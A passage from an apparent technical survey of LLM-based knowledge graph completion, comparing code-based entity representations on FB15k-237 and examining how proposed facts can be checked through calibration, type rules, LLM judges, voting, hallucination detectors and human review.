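If entities were tokens, an LLM could both read and write them. But WN18RR has 40,943 entities, more than the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's whole vocabulary. Recent systems instead spell each entity as a short sequence of codes from a small shared set, much as words share an alphabet. ReaLM makes the codes by residual quantization, which works as follows:

1. Train RotatE on the graph, which gives every entity a vector.
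2. Compare the vector with the 1,000 vectors in a first codebook and record the number of the nearest one. This is the first code.
3. Subtract the chosen vector from the entity's vector. What remains is the error of the first approximation.
4. Approximate this remainder with a second codebook, subtract again, and continue until the entity has 32 codes.

Adding up the 32 chosen vectors gives an approximation of the original:

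e ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c₃₂

In an invented example with two codebooks, the first contains the vectors (3, 1) and (0, 4), and the second contains (0.9, 0.1) and (−1, 0.8). The vectors of Apple and IBM are the same as in the TransE example.

| Entity | Vector | First code | Remainder | Second code | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Inc. | (4, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (3.9, 1.1) |
| IBM | (2, 2) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1.8) |
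| Lake Geneva | (−1, 5) | 2 | (−1, 1) | 2 | (−1, 4.8) |

Apple is written as 1-1, IBM as 1-2 and Lake Geneva as 2-2. The two companies share a first code because their vectors are close, and the second code distinguishes them. Training adjusts the codebooks to keep the rebuilt vectors close to the originals. In ReaLM's tests, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.986.

The developers then add 1,000 new tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3.2, one for each code number, and tune the model to read and write them. The token for code 17 stands for one vector in the first position and a different one in the thirtieth, so the model has to use the position to interpret it.

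ReaLM also encodes classes, such as "person" or "city", and predicts the answer's class separately. If the predicted entity belongs to another class, the program replaces it with a candidate from the predicted class. This raised MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.452 to 0.467. The check can catch answers of the wrong class, such as an actor where the question needs a place, but it can't detect a wrong answer of the right class.

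Lin and colleagues' SSQR represents each entity with 16 codes from a single codebook of 2,048 vectors. A graph neural network computes a vector for the entity from its surroundings in the graph, and another layer expands it into 16 vectors. The code for each is the number of the nearest codebook vector. Training requires the codes to contain enough information to tell true triples from false ones and to predict a vector of the entity's description. The prompt contains the question and 20 candidates from AdaProp, each entity with its codes, and the LLM writes the codes of the three candidates it ranks highest.

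*A Survey of Quantized Graph Representation Learning* (2025) includes one of these prompts, for finding the places that contain Valparaiso University. New York shares two of its 16 codes with California and two others with Massachusetts, so similar entities have few codes in common.

In *GS-Quant*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such codes are hard for an LLM to use because they mix general and specific features. They give each entity only four codes, and train the first to represent broad categories and the later ones to add detail. In their prompt for the WordNet question (telephone, verb group, ?), whose answer is "call", all 20 candidates have the same first code. "Dial", "telex", "telefax" and "wire" differ only in the fourth.

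The codes raised GS-Quant's Hits@1 on FB15k-237 from 30.3 to 38.6 and its MRR from 0.404 to 0.455. Re-ranking takes 0.18 seconds per question, or about two hours for the whole test, compared with a month for KG-BERT.

An LLM that answers in codes can still produce an answer outside the graph. Sixteen positions with 2,048 possible codes each allow about 10⁵³ sequences, while FB15k-237 has only 14,541 entities, so nearly every possible sequence matches no entity. The candidate list makes such sequences rare because the LLM can copy a valid one from it, and CoSC ignores any sequence that matches no candidate. Restricting generation to a prefix tree of the entities' code sequences would prevent unmatched sequences entirely.

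### How the systems compare on FB15k-237

The table lists published results in order of date. AdaProp has no language model, and the rest all use an LLM.

| System | Year | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaProp | 2023 | 0.417 | 33.1 | 58.5 |
| KICGPT | 2023 | 0.412 | 32.7 | 55.4 or 58.1 |
| Filter-then-Generate | 2024 | 0.392 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| SSQR | 2025 | 0.459 | 39.3 | 59.7 |
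| ReaLM | 2025 | 0.467 | 40.2 | 60.3 |
| GS-Quant | 2026 | 0.455 | 38.6 | 59.2 |
| CoSC | 2026 | 0.502 | 36.7 | 74.3 |

Until SSQR, the LLM systems in the table did no better than a graph model on its own. The three code-based systems that followed are clearly ahead of AdaProp, mostly in Hits@1. Their order is much less certain, partly because they start from different candidate lists. Xie and colleagues reran SSQR with Llama3-8B and candidates from CoLE, a weaker retriever than AdaProp, and its MRR was 0.428 instead of 0.459. Comparing each system with its own retriever better shows what the LLM adds.

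| System | Retriever | Retriever's MRR | System's MRR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-then-Generate | RotatE | 0.338 | 0.392 | 0.054 |
| SSQR, original | AdaProp | 0.417 | 0.459 | 0.042 |
| SSQR, rerun | CoLE | 0.389 | 0.428 | 0.039 |
| DIFT | CoLE | 0.389 | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| GS-Quant without codes | CoLE | 0.389 | 0.404 | 0.015 |
| GS-Quant | CoLE | 0.389 | 0.455 | 0.066 |

SSQR gained about the same amount from either retriever, so the weaker candidates explain nearly all of its drop. GS-Quant gained the most, and with AdaProp's candidates it might well overtake ReaLM. An LLM given only text added very little to CoLE's ranking.

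CoSC has the highest MRR in the table, but its figures are probably not comparable with the others. Its first stage closely follows SSQR, with 20 candidates from AdaProp and 16 codes per entity. Its second stage looks for entities with links similar to those of the entity in the question. If the question is a person's nationality, it finds the 50 entities that share the most links with that person and checks which nationalities the graph records for them. The support for a candidate e is

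support(e) = 1 − e^(−R/5)

where the e on the right is the mathematical constant and R adds up the links that the person shares with each similar entity of that nationality. If two British people share three links and two links with the person, R is 5 and the support for the United Kingdom is 0.63. CoSC multiplies this by a weight and adds it to a score for the candidate's place in the first ranking, which is 1 for first place and 0.89 for second. With a weight of 0.5, the United Kingdom would rise from second place, with a total of 1.20, above an unsupported first candidate with 1.00.

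It is unclear how CoSC counts questions. FB15k-237 has 20,466 test facts, and hiding each end in turn gives 40,932 questions. CoSC reports results on "all 22,850" test queries, which matches neither number. It most likely merges questions with the same known entity and relation, which would average about 1.8 expected answers per question. The paper's wording fits this, since a question scores zero only if none of its right answers is among the candidates.

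Merging questions can change the score a great deal. Suppose a question about a film's cast has five expected answers, which a system ranks 3rd, 15th, 18th, 40th and 90th. The standard test treats each answer as a separate question, and only one of the five ranks in the top ten, so Hits@10 is 20%. If the merged question takes the rank of its best answer, Hits@10 is 100%.

CoSC's Hits@10 of 74.3 also suggests that its results were counted differently. The second stage only reorders the first ten candidates, so this score must come from the first stage, yet SSQR, with much the same design and the same retriever, scored 59.7. CoSC's developers also copied the other systems' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning them, and they leave a fully controlled comparison to future work. Until someone scores CoSC in the standard way, ReaLM's 0.467 is the best comparable result in the table.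 Its lead of 0.012 over GS-Quant is too small to settle which method is better.

### Ranking gains and false facts

NaviGATE, Filter-then-Generate, GS-Quant and CoSC report only ranking measures. A higher rank need not mean fewer false facts, as one of GS-Quant's examples shows. For a question about degrees at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, the version without codes answered "Master of Arts", and GS-Quant gave the expected "Bachelor of Arts". The college awards both, so the answer counted as wrong was true. In another example, the codes corrected an error. Asked which medal Bohemia had won at the Olympics, the version without codes answered "2010 Winter Olympics", and GS-Quant answered "Bronze medal".

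SSQR and ReaLM also ran triple classification, which comes closer to measuring false facts because half of the test triples are false. Both papers report precision, the share of accepted triples that are true, and recall, the share of true triples that the system accepts. In a balanced test, these give the share of false triples that it accepts:

false triples accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

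For KoPA, this is 0.941 × 0.292 / 0.708 = 0.39. The table applies the formula to the FB15k-237N results that Guo and colleagues list. All values are percentages.

| System | Accuracy | True triples accepted | False triples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 68.4 | 66.4 | 30 |
| Alpaca, untuned | 56.1 | 97.4 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 60.2 | 24.0 | 4 |
| KG-LLaMA, tuned on text | 74.8 | 96.2 | 47 |
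| KoPA | 77.7 | 94.1 | 39 |
| SSQR with Llama 3.1 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 28 |
| ReaLM | 81.4 | 88.6 | 26 |

Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, accepted nearly every triple, and GPT-3.5 rejected nearly every one. Among the tuned systems, graph structure reduced errors. KG-LLaMA, which learned from text alone, accepted 47% of the false triples. ReaLM, which used graph structure, accepted 26%, though it also rejected more true triples than KG-LLaMA did.

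Even ReaLM's rate is far too high for adding facts automatically. If one in ten proposed triples were true and the rates stayed the same, only about 28% of the triples that ReaLM accepted would be true. PKGC, which uses neither codes nor an LLM, reached 84.4% accuracy on the same graph in 2022, though the two tests may not contain the same false triples.

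## Checking a proposed fact before it enters the graph

A checker that classifies 90% of test triples correctly can still let many false facts into a graph. Half the triples in test sets such as WN11 and FB13 are true, because their makers paired every true triple with a false one, but most proposed facts are usually false. If a model names ten candidate birthplaces for one person, at least nine of the ten triples are false.

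Suppose a completion method proposes 1,000 facts, of which 50 are true, and a checker correctly judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. It accepts 45 of the 50 true facts, but also 95 of the 950 false ones. Of the 140 facts it accepts, 45, or 32%, are true. On a test set where half the facts are true, 90% of those the same checker accepts would be true.

### What a second check adds

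A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's, meaning that it is no more likely to accept a false fact when the first check has accepted it. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 proposals when each check is right 90% of the time.

| Stage | True facts left | False facts left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
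| After two | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| After three | 36.5 | 1 | 97% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a fact is true by the same number, called the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of true facts accepted / share of false facts accepted)

Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds that a proposed fact is true start at 1 to 19, then rise to 9 to 19 after one check and 81 to 19 after two. But each check also discards a tenth of the true facts it receives.

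Real checkers often make the same errors. If the second checker let through half of the 95 false facts instead of a tenth, only 46% of the accepted facts would be true.

The share of proposed facts that are true matters as much as the checker's accuracy. KG-BERT classified 93.5% of WN11 triples correctly. If it did equally well on 1,000 proposals of which 50 were true, 43% of the facts it accepted would be true. In GPTKB, by contrast, about 94.5% of triples were true before any check. For every 1,000 of these triples, a checker that is 90% accurate would discard about 95 true facts to remove 50 false ones.

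### Calibration and the choice of a threshold

Most checkers produce a score, and the user has to decide how high it must be. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of right answers, so that 90% of the triples with a score of 0.9 are true. For triple classification, Yao and colleagues trained KG-BERT on equal numbers of true and false triples, so its scores can at best be calibrated for a half-true list. If a share π of the proposals is true, the corrected odds are

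s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

where s is the score. With 5% true proposals, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 1/19, or a 32% chance of being true. A score of 0.99 gives 84%, and it takes about 0.994 to reach 90%.

The correction assumes that false proposals resemble the negative triples used in training, but they rarely do. Most random negatives are absurd, while a completion method's errors are plausible. On Lv and colleagues' hard negatives, KG-BERT was right 57.6% of the time. A check that weak would raise the share of true facts only from 5% to about 7%.

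A safer way to calibrate is to have people label a few hundred real proposals and count how many are true at each score level. The sample has to come from the gaps the method will fill. Veseli and colleagues set GPT-3's cut-offs on facts that Wikidata already held, and only 14% of its confident answers about missing capitals were right.

Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers coverage, the share of true facts that enter the graph. The results of a hypothetical run over the same 1,000 proposals might look like this.

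| Accept scores above | True facts accepted | False facts accepted | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 35 | 15 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 2 | 91% | 40% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a false fact does. If one false fact cancels the benefit of nine true ones, a fact is worth adding only when its calibrated probability exceeds 0.9.

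A system can also use two thresholds and focus its checking on the triples that score between them. *LEC-KG* (2026), which builds a graph from documents on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, ranks the extracted triples by RotatE score. It adds the top 30% directly to RotatE's training set, has an LLM check the middle band, and discards the bottom 25%. Fixed percentages are risky because they ignore how many triples are true. Among the 1,000 proposals above, the top 30% would contain at least 250 false facts. Triples extracted from text are more likely to be true than those proposals, but any errors in the top band still become training data and can raise the scores of similar errors in the next round.

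### Rules on entity types

Checking entity types takes very little compute. DBpedia, for example, records the expected subject and object types for many of its relations. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) compared these expected types with the recorded types of the entities. This check rejects (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad), because an occupation can't be a city.

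In a test on 1,243 triples about 50 well-known entities, 98% of the triples that the strictest version of the rule accepted were valid, but it accepted only 49% of all the valid triples. Many of the wrong rejections came from faulty relation definitions. For example, DBpedia defined academic discipline as a relation that only academic journals could have, so the rule rejected the triple linking Albert Einstein to physics. After Andrade and colleagues rewrote the definitions of several dozen relations by hand, the rule accepted 73% of the valid triples with the same precision.

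"Valid" here means that a triple makes sense. The guidelines told annotators to ignore factual accuracy, so the 98% does not measure truth. The rule works best as a first filter, and it adds nothing if the completion method already proposes only entities of the right type.

### Asking an LLM, with and without sources

The simplest LLM check is to ask the model whether a proposed fact is true, without giving it any sources. Riva, Ferrara and Montanelli (2026), in *Open-World Knowledge Graph Completion with Linguistic Noise*, tested GPT-5-mini this way on two sets of triples, about half of them true in each set. Its F1 was 0.83 on a DBpedia taxonomy of living things and 0.73 on triples from WN18RR. These scores are less impressive than they look, because accepting every triple in a half-true set gives an F1 of about 0.67.

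When Riva and colleagues added words of doubt, as in "Villa maybe has hypernym house", F1 on WN18RR also dropped, to 0.54. They acknowledge that "no" is not clearly a wrong answer to that sentence. But a fact extracted from text could also fail the check because the text was cautiously worded.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) presents FactCheck, a much broader test of five LLMs from 2024 on 13,530 facts from three sources. The LLMs judged each fact first from memory and then with passages from web pages. To find the pages, a program turned each triple into a sentence and several questions, searched Google for them, and kept the ten most relevant results. It excluded the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia facts, because a page that supplied a fact is not independent evidence for it.

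Shami and colleagues report F1 separately for true and false facts. The table gives accuracy for two of the models, calculated from these scores and, where available, the published error counts.

| Test set | Share true | Gemma2-9B, memory | Gemma2-9B, web text | GPT-4o mini, memory | GPT-4o mini, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 75% | 90% | 65% | 91% |
| DBpedia | 85% | 76% | 68% | 46% | 64% |
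| YAGO | 99% | 70% | 85% | 32% | 80% |

Web text helped greatly on FactBench, which has only ten relations and whose false facts are altered versions of true ones. It lowered Gemma2's accuracy on DBpedia, which has 1,092 relations and naturally occurring errors. Accepting every fact would have been 85% accurate on DBpedia and 99% accurate on YAGO, better than either model, but would have caught no errors.

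The YAGO results show the base-rate problem in reverse, because only about 14 of the 1,386 sampled facts are false. With web text, Gemma2 rejected roughly 200 facts, of which about three were false. A person reviewing its rejections would have spent nearly all their time on true facts.

Retrieval is also slow. On FactBench, Gemma2 took about 0.2 seconds to check a triple from memory and 2.3 seconds with web text, and fetching the pages for one triple took nearly six minutes.

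### Several models voting

Voting should remove many errors if the checkers make different ones. If four independent checkers are each right 90% of the time and a fact needs at least three votes, they would accept 47 of the 50 true facts in the earlier example and only about 4 of the 950 false ones. Of the accepted facts, 93% would be true.

Shami and colleagues tested this rule with four open models and used another model to break ties. On FactBench with web text, the vote had F1 scores of 0.91 on true facts and 0.89 on false ones, the same as Gemma2 alone. The models had similar knowledge and made many of the same errors. Giving them the same passages made them agree more, reducing tied votes from 14–21% to 6%. Agreement among models that read the same page is therefore weak evidence that a fact is true.

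Newer models with stricter rules do better. In 2026, Shihab and colleagues used a panel of three LLMs that was right in about 95% of its verdicts but reached a verdict on only two thirds of the labelled triples.

### How LLM judges fail

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to judge triples in CREATE, a test in which LLMs connect two entities through chains of triples. One author labelled 346 model-written triples with the help of web search. Against these labels, the judge accepted 77% of the true triples and 6% of the false ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false triples) of 0.86.

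Of the triples the judge accepted, 98% were true. This precision depends on the share of true triples in the sample, which the published scores imply was about 79%. If only 5% had been true, the same judge would have accepted 38.5 true triples and 57 false ones for every 1,000 it checked, so its precision would have been 40%.

The judge erred most often because it misread an entity or relation, or because the entity was little known. Most of its errors were rejections of true triples: it rejected about 63 true triples and accepted 4 false ones. These rejections hurt completion because the facts missing from a graph often concern little-known entities. A description of the subject can help with misread names. The LLM judge that Hu and colleagues used for GPTKB confirmed far fewer triples without one.

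Retrieved text does not fully solve the problem of little-known facts. Giordano and Razniewski tested their retrieval-based judge on facts extracted from Wikipedia and on copies whose object they had replaced with one from another entity's triple. It accepted 91.5% of the originals and 2.2% of the copies, a likelihood ratio of about 42. At these rates, if 5% of proposals were true, 69% of those it accepted would be true. But it accepted only 56.2% of the facts from other web pages, partly because it failed to find the right passage and partly because some of those facts were off-topic or wrong. Swapped objects are also easier to reject than a completion model's best guesses.

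### OMNIA step by step

OMNIA, by Ieng and colleagues, both proposes and checks facts, so it shows how the steps work together. It uses only the graph and an LLM, with no outside documents.

1. **Candidates from similar entities.** OMNIA groups head entities that share a relation and tail. In a graph about COVID-19, remdesivir and chloroquine both have the link (inhibits, 2019-nCoV), so they form a group. Every fact about one member then becomes a candidate for the others. Since the graph contains (remdesivir, treats, SARS-CoV-2), OMNIA proposes (chloroquine, treats, SARS-CoV-2).
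2. **An embedding filter.** TransE scores each candidate, and OMNIA drops those that score worse than a threshold. Ieng and colleagues tried four thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1 on a validation set.
3. **LLM verification.** Mistral-7B judges the remaining candidates, either as triples or as sentences. In the best setting, the prompt also contains the two most similar triples from the graph.

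Ieng and colleagues count the chloroquine triple as a missing fact because a source document reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug for emergency use. The agency withdrew that approval in June 2020, which shows that a proposed fact can agree with its source and still be wrong.

To test the system, they removed 20% of the triples from each graph and counted how many survived each step.

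| Graph | Triples removed | Candidates | Removed triples among them | Candidates after the filter | Removed triples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-M sample | 11,997 | 9.05 million | 8,476 | 2.62 million | 5,024 |
| FB15k-237 sample | 11,854 | 4.89 million | 5,818 | 2.85 million | 3,836 |
| Socio-Economic | 12,347 | 6.49 million | 1,186 | 1.95 million | 607 |

Trying every combination of entities and relations on CoDEx-M would give 13 billion candidates, about 1,400 times as many as grouping does. Grouping works poorly on the sparse Socio-Economic graph, where few entities share links.

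The filter is weak. On FB15k-237 it did little better than deleting candidates at random, keeping 66% of the removed triples and 58% of all candidates. On CoDEx-M it doubled the share of removed triples among the candidates, but only from about one in 1,070 to one in 520.

Mistral-7B's best F1 on the three public graphs ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, with the highest score on CoDEx-M. On Socio-Economic, it scored below DistMult's 0.74. KG-BERT scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on the public graphs, below the 0.67 of a program that accepts every proposed fact. Ieng and colleagues report training the rival models on OMNIA's candidates, nearly all of them false, which may have put KG-BERT at a disadvantage.

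All these scores come from sets of 500 triples, half of them true. A checker that is right about 91% of both true and false triples has an F1 of 0.91 on such a set. Applied to the 2.62 million filtered candidates from CoDEx-M, it would accept about 4,570 of the removed triples and 235,000 others, for a precision of about 2%. To reach 90% precision, it could accept only about one false candidate in 5,000. Some of the others are surely true facts that CoDEx-M never listed, so the real precision would be higher, but Ieng and colleagues did not measure it. In the setting that gave an F1 of 0.91, Mistral-7B took about six seconds per triple on one graphics card, so checking the whole list would take about six months.

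OMNIA's design is sensible, but these results are not evidence that its output is accurate enough to add to the graph. People could settle this by checking a random sample of the triples it accepts from the full list of candidates.

### LUCID and KG-Guard

Two detectors from 2026 are designed to catch hallucinated answers in a related task, question answering over a graph, in which a program retrieves triples relevant to a question and an LLM picks the answer from them. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled the responses of three such systems by hand and found hallucinations in 29.65% on average. When asked for a business conference that PLS Inc sponsors, one LLM chose Dealmakers Expo because the name sounded right, although the retrieved triples listed a different event, MarketMakers, as a business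 conference.

The LUCID detector measures the LLM's attention to each retrieved entity and relation while it writes its answer, and how closely each relation matches the question. A graph neural network combines these numbers with the links between the triples and outputs the probability of a hallucination. LUCID requires the LLM's internal attention weights, so it cannot be used with models available only through a company's interface.

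KG-Guard (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) needs only the question, the retrieved triples and the answers. It marks the answers and the entities named in the question, passes the graph through a small neural network, and labels each answer separately. Its F1 was 82.0, 87.4 and 84.3 on three test sets. About 72% of the answers in the last two sets were hallucinated, so if F1 measures the detection of hallucinated answers, flagging every answer would score about 83.5. Answer F1 rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points when Sawczyn and colleagues returned the flagged answers to the LLM for another attempt, which is better evidence of KG-Guard's value.

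Neither detector was built for completion. Both look for signs that the retrieved triples support an answer, but completion seeks facts that are missing from the graph, so a true proposal may have only indirect support there, or none. KG-Guard is also trained on labels that treat any answer outside the expected list as hallucinated, so true but unlisted answers would count as errors. Someone could retrain it on proposals that people have checked, but there is no published test of this.

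### Human review

People are still the most reliable check, but they are slow. Shami and colleagues report that verifying a single fact against several sources can take minutes. At three minutes each, the 1,000 proposals would take 50 hours, and the 140 that pass one automatic check would take seven hours. Judging only whether a triple makes sense is much faster. In a pilot, Andrade and colleagues each went through 3,692 triples in about 80 minutes.

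Automatic judges can save most of the labour of checking triples while leaving the final decision to people. In *ThinkEval* (2025), GPT-4o filtered triples with 88% precision and 86% recall. People still did the final verification, but their work fell by 70 to 75%, with a small loss of accuracy.

Reviewers need clear instructions and a way to measure disagreement. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) mixed 120 triples from two systems so that annotators did not know which system each came from. They judged separately whether the source supported the triple, whether the relation and entities were right, and whether the triple was useful. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), two annotators independently checked facts from Wikidata, including whether the list of answers was complete. Spot-checks then continued until a full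 round found no errors.

Percent agreement between reviewers is misleadingly high when true facts are rare. Two reviewers who each reject 95% of triples at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance. *TripleGrader* (2026) is a web tool for reviewers who grade triples on a scale such as 0 to 10, so that a partly correct triple gets partial credit. It uses a weighted kappa, which treats scores of 9 and 10 as a small disagreement and scores of 1 and 9 as a large one.

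When a list is too long to review in full, people can check a random sample to estimate its precision. If about 90% of the accepted facts are true, a sample of roughly 140 estimates the precision to within five percentage points, however long the list is.

LLMs are a poor substitute for people in this step. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, found that accuracy estimates based on LLM verdicts could be off by up to 45%. They instead had several LLMs vote on every triple, grouped entities with similar average votes, and had people check a sample from each group. The accuracy estimate weights each group by its size. If the votes separate reliable entities from doubtful ones, each group is fairly uniform and a small sample is enough to estimate its accuracy. The method reduced annotation costs by 11 to 54% compared with existing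 sampling methods. Wrong votes make the groups less uniform, so people have to check more triples, but the estimate stays unbiased.
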